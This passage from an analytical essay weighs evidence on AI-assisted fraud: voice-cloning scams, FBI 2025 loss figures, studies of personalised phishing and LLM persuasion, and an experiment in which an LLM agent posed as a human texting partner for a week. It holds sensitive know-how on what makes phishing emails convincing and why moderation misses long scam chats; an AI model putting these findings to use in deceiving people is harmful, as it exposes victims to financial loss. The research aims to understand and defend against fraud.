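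This account comes from Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice, but it is unclear how the sources knew this. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. The theft seems well established, since Milan prosecutors are investigating a suspect, but the use of a cloned voice is less certain. Any cloned voice was only part of the deception, because the request arrived in writing.

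In a larger case, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges in November 2026 against three men over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million from companies by imitating their executives and outside lawyers. The men targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. The victims included hospital systems in Missouri and California, a bank in Rhode Island and a pet food company in Florida. Police arrested the men in Spain and Britain, and the United States is seeking their extradition.

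Press reports describe the technology as AI, and *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) specifies fake voices and video. Prosecutors used the term "super intelligence" in the US Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), but the term is not evidence of an unusually capable system. They did not name the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). The charges of wire fraud, identity theft and money laundering do not require the use of AI, so a conviction might not establish how the callers produced the voices.

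Reports of such frauds tend to become more certain as people repeat them. Wenger and colleagues mention an early case in which criminals mimicked a chief executive's voice and ordered a subordinate to transfer money. In their introduction, they write that the criminals "apparently" used synthetic speech. A page later, they state this as fact.

In the fourth case, in 2025, fraudsters used AI to imitate an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad, Reuters reports. Moratti later got the money back. This fits the part of prediction 5 about phone fraud better than the part about fake political speeches, because the callers wanted money. A clearer political case is from January 2024, when automated calls imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. The clone is not in doubt in that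 case, because a political consultant admitted to commissioning the calls.

### The FBI's first count

Individual cases cannot show how common this kind of fraud is. The best available figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. For 2025 the FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time, so there is no trend yet. It received 22,364 of them, about 2% of roughly a million complaints. The losses were as follows:

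| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

Investment scams, which have little to do with the phone fraud that Seymour expected, account for 71% of the $893 million. In these scams, criminals use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once, or to make videos in which celebrities and executives seem to endorse a scheme. In some cases the criminals may not have used AI at all, since a victim of a fake "AI trading" scheme could also mention AI in a complaint.

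Business email compromise also includes requests by phone, and the FBI lists voice cloning among its methods. But the $30.3 million includes losses from machine-written emails too, so the share that involved a cloned voice must be smaller. The closest thing to a figure for voice cloning alone is the little over $5 million that victims reported losing to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble.

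The count depends on what victims noticed, and they may report a clone when there was none. They can also easily miss one, as the students on the video call did. Victims rarely have a recording to check afterwards, and the FBI believes that many do not realise AI was involved. It cites the fact that AI-related investment losses were far below total investment losses, but this is weak evidence because the other scams may not have used AI.

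Victims can also suspect AI when none was used. When participants in Wenger and colleagues' listening test heard two genuine recordings of the same famous person, they said the speakers were different 7% of the time and were unsure another 17% of the time. Participants were more suspicious of the clones when told that some of the speech might be fake, and news stories about cloning could have a similar effect on fraud victims. An employee who has sent a company's money to a criminal may also prefer to think that the voice was a perfect copy.

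Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI. If one victim in 200 had wrongly blamed AI, those mistakes would account for about 124 of the 135. The average loss in those 135 cases was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise in general. Criminals may save voice cloning for bigger targets, or companies that lose more may look harder for an explanation.

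Still, the true losses are probably higher than the FBI's figure. The scheme in the New York indictment allegedly took more than four times the $30.3 million that the FBI recorded for all AI-linked business email compromise in 2025. Both figures can be right, because the scheme ran for longer than a year and had victims outside the United States. But some of the companies it deceived may well have reported the fraud without linking it to AI, or never reported it to the FBI.

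## Whether messages tailored to one person persuade better

Prediction 1 assumes that a message works better when its sender knows something about the recipient. SNAP_R relied on this when it built each post around a word its target often used. Such knowledge may help a lot with one goal and hardly at all with another. People can open a link in a second because an email looks like routine work, but changing an opinion usually takes an argument, and winning a stranger's trust can take weeks.

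Seymour and Tully measured only clicks and made no claim about changing political opinions. Seymour later said cloned voices could be used for fake political speeches, but he didn't predict that the speeches would change voters' minds. Even *A Simulated Cyberattack on Twitter* (2018), which borrowed SNAP_R's method to study partisans before that year's US midterms, examined how likely people were to click on a link from a fake news outlet.

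### Workplace details and clicks

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much detail helps. The researchers asked 180 American workers for facts about their jobs, and GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each worker, two at each of four levels of detail. The workers rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. The study produced 1,436 usable ratings.

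| Facts given to GPT-4o | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| The above, plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| The above, plus job duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| The above, plus a colleague's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

On average, each added level of detail raised the rating by 2.4 points and the odds of someone saying they would click by 28%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 28% increase would raise a 32% chance to about 38%. But adding job duties made no difference to stated clicks, and only the most detailed emails did clearly better than the least detailed ones.

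The way an email used the colleague's name may have mattered more than the number of facts it included. In 300 of the 358 most detailed emails, a named sender mentioned the colleague, and participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of them. The totals Francia and colleagues report imply that participants would have opened the link in only 12 of the other 58 (21%), a lower rate than for emails that used only the employer's name. GPT-4o chose the senders itself, so those 58 emails may have differed in other ways too.

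Added details made an email less convincing when they were wrong. One email mentioned lesson plans to someone who never wrote any, and another came from an events team that the recipient's workplace did not have. Vague references, such as one to a conference without any specifics, also raised suspicion. Sometimes getting an email at all seemed suspicious, because a real colleague would have called or used Microsoft Teams. About a third of the participants' comments on how well an email fitted their work were negative. An attacker can find someone's job title online much more easily than they can find out an office's habits.

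More detail also reduced reporting among participants who would not open the link. The share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while more said they would just delete it. This would help an attacker because a company's security team would get fewer warnings.

These survey answers are weak evidence about real clicks. The participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, and they saw no genuine emails. Nearly a third still said they would open the link in the least detailed emails, though saying so in a survey has no consequences. That is more than five times the rate at which comparable Braunschweig staff clicked on generic emails. The comparison between levels of detail is more reliable because the same people rated all four, but someone looking for signs of fraud may weigh details differently from someone hurrying through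 an inbox. The participants had also supplied the facts used in the emails, whereas an attacker has to find them.

### When the program finds the wrong person

Finding a target's personal details automatically is error-prone. *Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a master's thesis from Milan, describes a program that starts with an email address, guesses the owner's name, searches for social media profiles and picks a topic for the email. In tests on people whose real profiles Maroni knew, the topic suited the profile the program had found in 85.5% of cases but suited the real person in only 50.5%, largely because the program had often found somebody else's profile.

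Maroni also sent real emails. Eight of 28 people clicked on a personalised one, compared with 1 of 28 on a generic one. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups were not comparable. The personalised emails went to volunteers from courses related to cybersecurity and machine learning, while the generic ones went to people from a university mailing list about three weeks later. Three people replied to the personalised emails. One pointed out a wrong name, another pointed out a wrong interest, and the third recognised the phishing.

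Brachten's (2025) master's thesis at Utrecht University, based on a field experiment at a professional services firm, has a similar weakness. Employees clicked on AI-personalised phishing emails more often than on generic ones, and more often completed the requested action. However, the figures for generic emails came from a historical benchmark, so differences in timing or subject could explain the gain. The project's web page, Utrecht University's *Welcome to our study on Generative AI effectiveness in email*, describes a randomised trial with a control group, which would have been a much better test.

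In Brachten's experiment, emails fitted to the organisation led more people to complete the action than emails fitted to the individual, possibly because very personal messages made people suspicious. In Braunschweig, the people with the most information publicly available about them clicked least on the LLM's messages. Some accurate context probably increases clicks, but there is little evidence that senders who know the most about their targets are the most successful.

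### Changing opinions

The best-known evidence that LLMs are more persuasive when they know their audience comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people in the United States hold short debates with either another participant or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

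When GPT-4 had these facts, the people debating it had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human without the facts (95% confidence interval, 26% to 161%). Put another way, Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding ties.

But that comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of the information. The original article reported a significant difference between the two (P = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). Personalisation may well have helped, but the experiment no longer establishes that it did.

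Humans did not benefit measurably from the same facts, although they had only a few minutes to read and use them. GPT-4's style was much the same with or without the facts, but Salvi and colleagues suspect that it raised different points when it had them.

A far larger set of experiments found that personalisation had a real but small effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered 76,977 British adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Conversations with the LLMs averaged nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, with that of a control group that had no such conversation.

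They tried three ways of personalising the conversation. The simplest was to give the LLM the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. The others also used facts such as age and party affiliation to train the model or select its replies. The average gain was 0.43 percentage points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method gained more than one point. Other changes made more difference:

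| Change | Average gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Giving the LLM personal information | 0.43 points |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 points |
| Telling the LLM to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Selecting replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 points |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 points |

The reward model was a second model that predicted how much a reply would change the participant's mind. For each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change it most. This increased the persuasive effect of commercial models by only about 0.63 points, hardly more than personalisation did. The developers' training mattered much more, since two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

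Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so tailoring messages to the participant had roughly the same effect as adding one or two claims. The claims did not have to be true, and the methods that made the LLMs more persuasive also made them less accurate.

### How both experiments can be right

The 81% and the 0.43 points measure different things. The 81% is a change in odds between an LLM that had personal information and a human who did not. The 0.43 points are the difference, on a 100-point scale, between an LLM with personal information and one without it. After the correction, the like-for-like estimate from Salvi and colleagues is compatible with a small effect, because its interval runs from a slight decrease in the odds to more than double. Hackenburg and colleagues had about 85 times as many participants, so they could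 measure a small effect precisely.

Personal information may also have helped more in the debates because GPT-4's replies were short. Salvi and colleagues told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its choice of arguments mattered more. In the British experiments, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation when told to use information. With that many claims, it matters less which one suits the listener. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

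Earlier work had a similar result. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts restate their finding that tailoring political messages to people's demographic attributes did not make the messages more persuasive. They add that this does not show that personalisation is ineffective, and that a benefit might appear with stronger models or other methods.

None of this refutes prediction 1. In a political debate, the participant knows someone is arguing a case and can judge the argument, whereas a phishing email works best if the recipient never thinks to judge it. A colleague's name can make the email look routine, even though it doesn't make the request more reasonable. Personal facts could therefore do more to get people to click than to change their opinions.

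### Trust over a week

In romance baiting, criminals befriend someone online, often over weeks or months, and then steer them to a fake investment platform. They need little research beforehand because the victim tells them what they want to know. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an LLM could do the befriending.

For seven days, 22 volunteers each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were people. One was an LLM agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation. The agent had an invented life story, a plan for each day and summaries of earlier chats. It delayed its replies, made small typing errors and sometimes restarted a conversation after a silence. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

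The volunteers trusted the LLM more (p = 0.007), and 46% installed its app, compared with 18% for the human's. The trust result is stronger. The installation rates represent about 10 people and 4 people, and because the same people received both requests, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's. The LLM also recommended a different kind of app, a productivity app rather than the human's puzzle game.

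The human partners were also weak competition for the LLM. They had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work, whereas real scammers often have months of practice. Gressel and colleagues asked the volunteers to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment does not show whether an LLM could keep the attention of a stranger who was free to ignore it.

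Personal information is unlikely to explain the gap, since both partners could learn about the volunteer in the same way. The LLM's advantage seems to have been the attention it gave participants, who praised it for listening well and being positive, and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. Conversation also let it recover from mistakes, which a single email with the wrong name doesn't allow. When the LLM forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, apologizing for being forgetful was enough.

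### One message or a long conversation

For someone with savings to lose, a long conversation is probably more dangerous than a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with two LLMs were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a written message, and that over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. They studied political opinions, but fraud losses are consistent with their results. Investment fraud, the FBI category closest to romance baiting, cost victims nearly three times as much as business email compromise in 2025, though not all investment fraud involves a long friendship.

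Long conversations are also hard to moderate because each message can be harmless on its own. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented romance-baiting dialogues through three commercial moderation tools. The tools flagged some of them, but always for the wrong reason. For example, one tool labeled friendly teasing as harassment.

A single message is still enough to steal a password, and an attacker who wants access to a company's accounts may not need a week of friendly chat. Romance baiting also depends on a stranger answering the first message, and automated personalisation of the kind Seymour and Tully built could help get that reply.

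Criminals already use LLMs in these conversations, though mostly to assist people. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked and forced to work. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 of the insiders about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None described an operation that had automated the whole scam. Senior staff still handled the final stage, in which the victim hands over money. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to further automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than an LLM.
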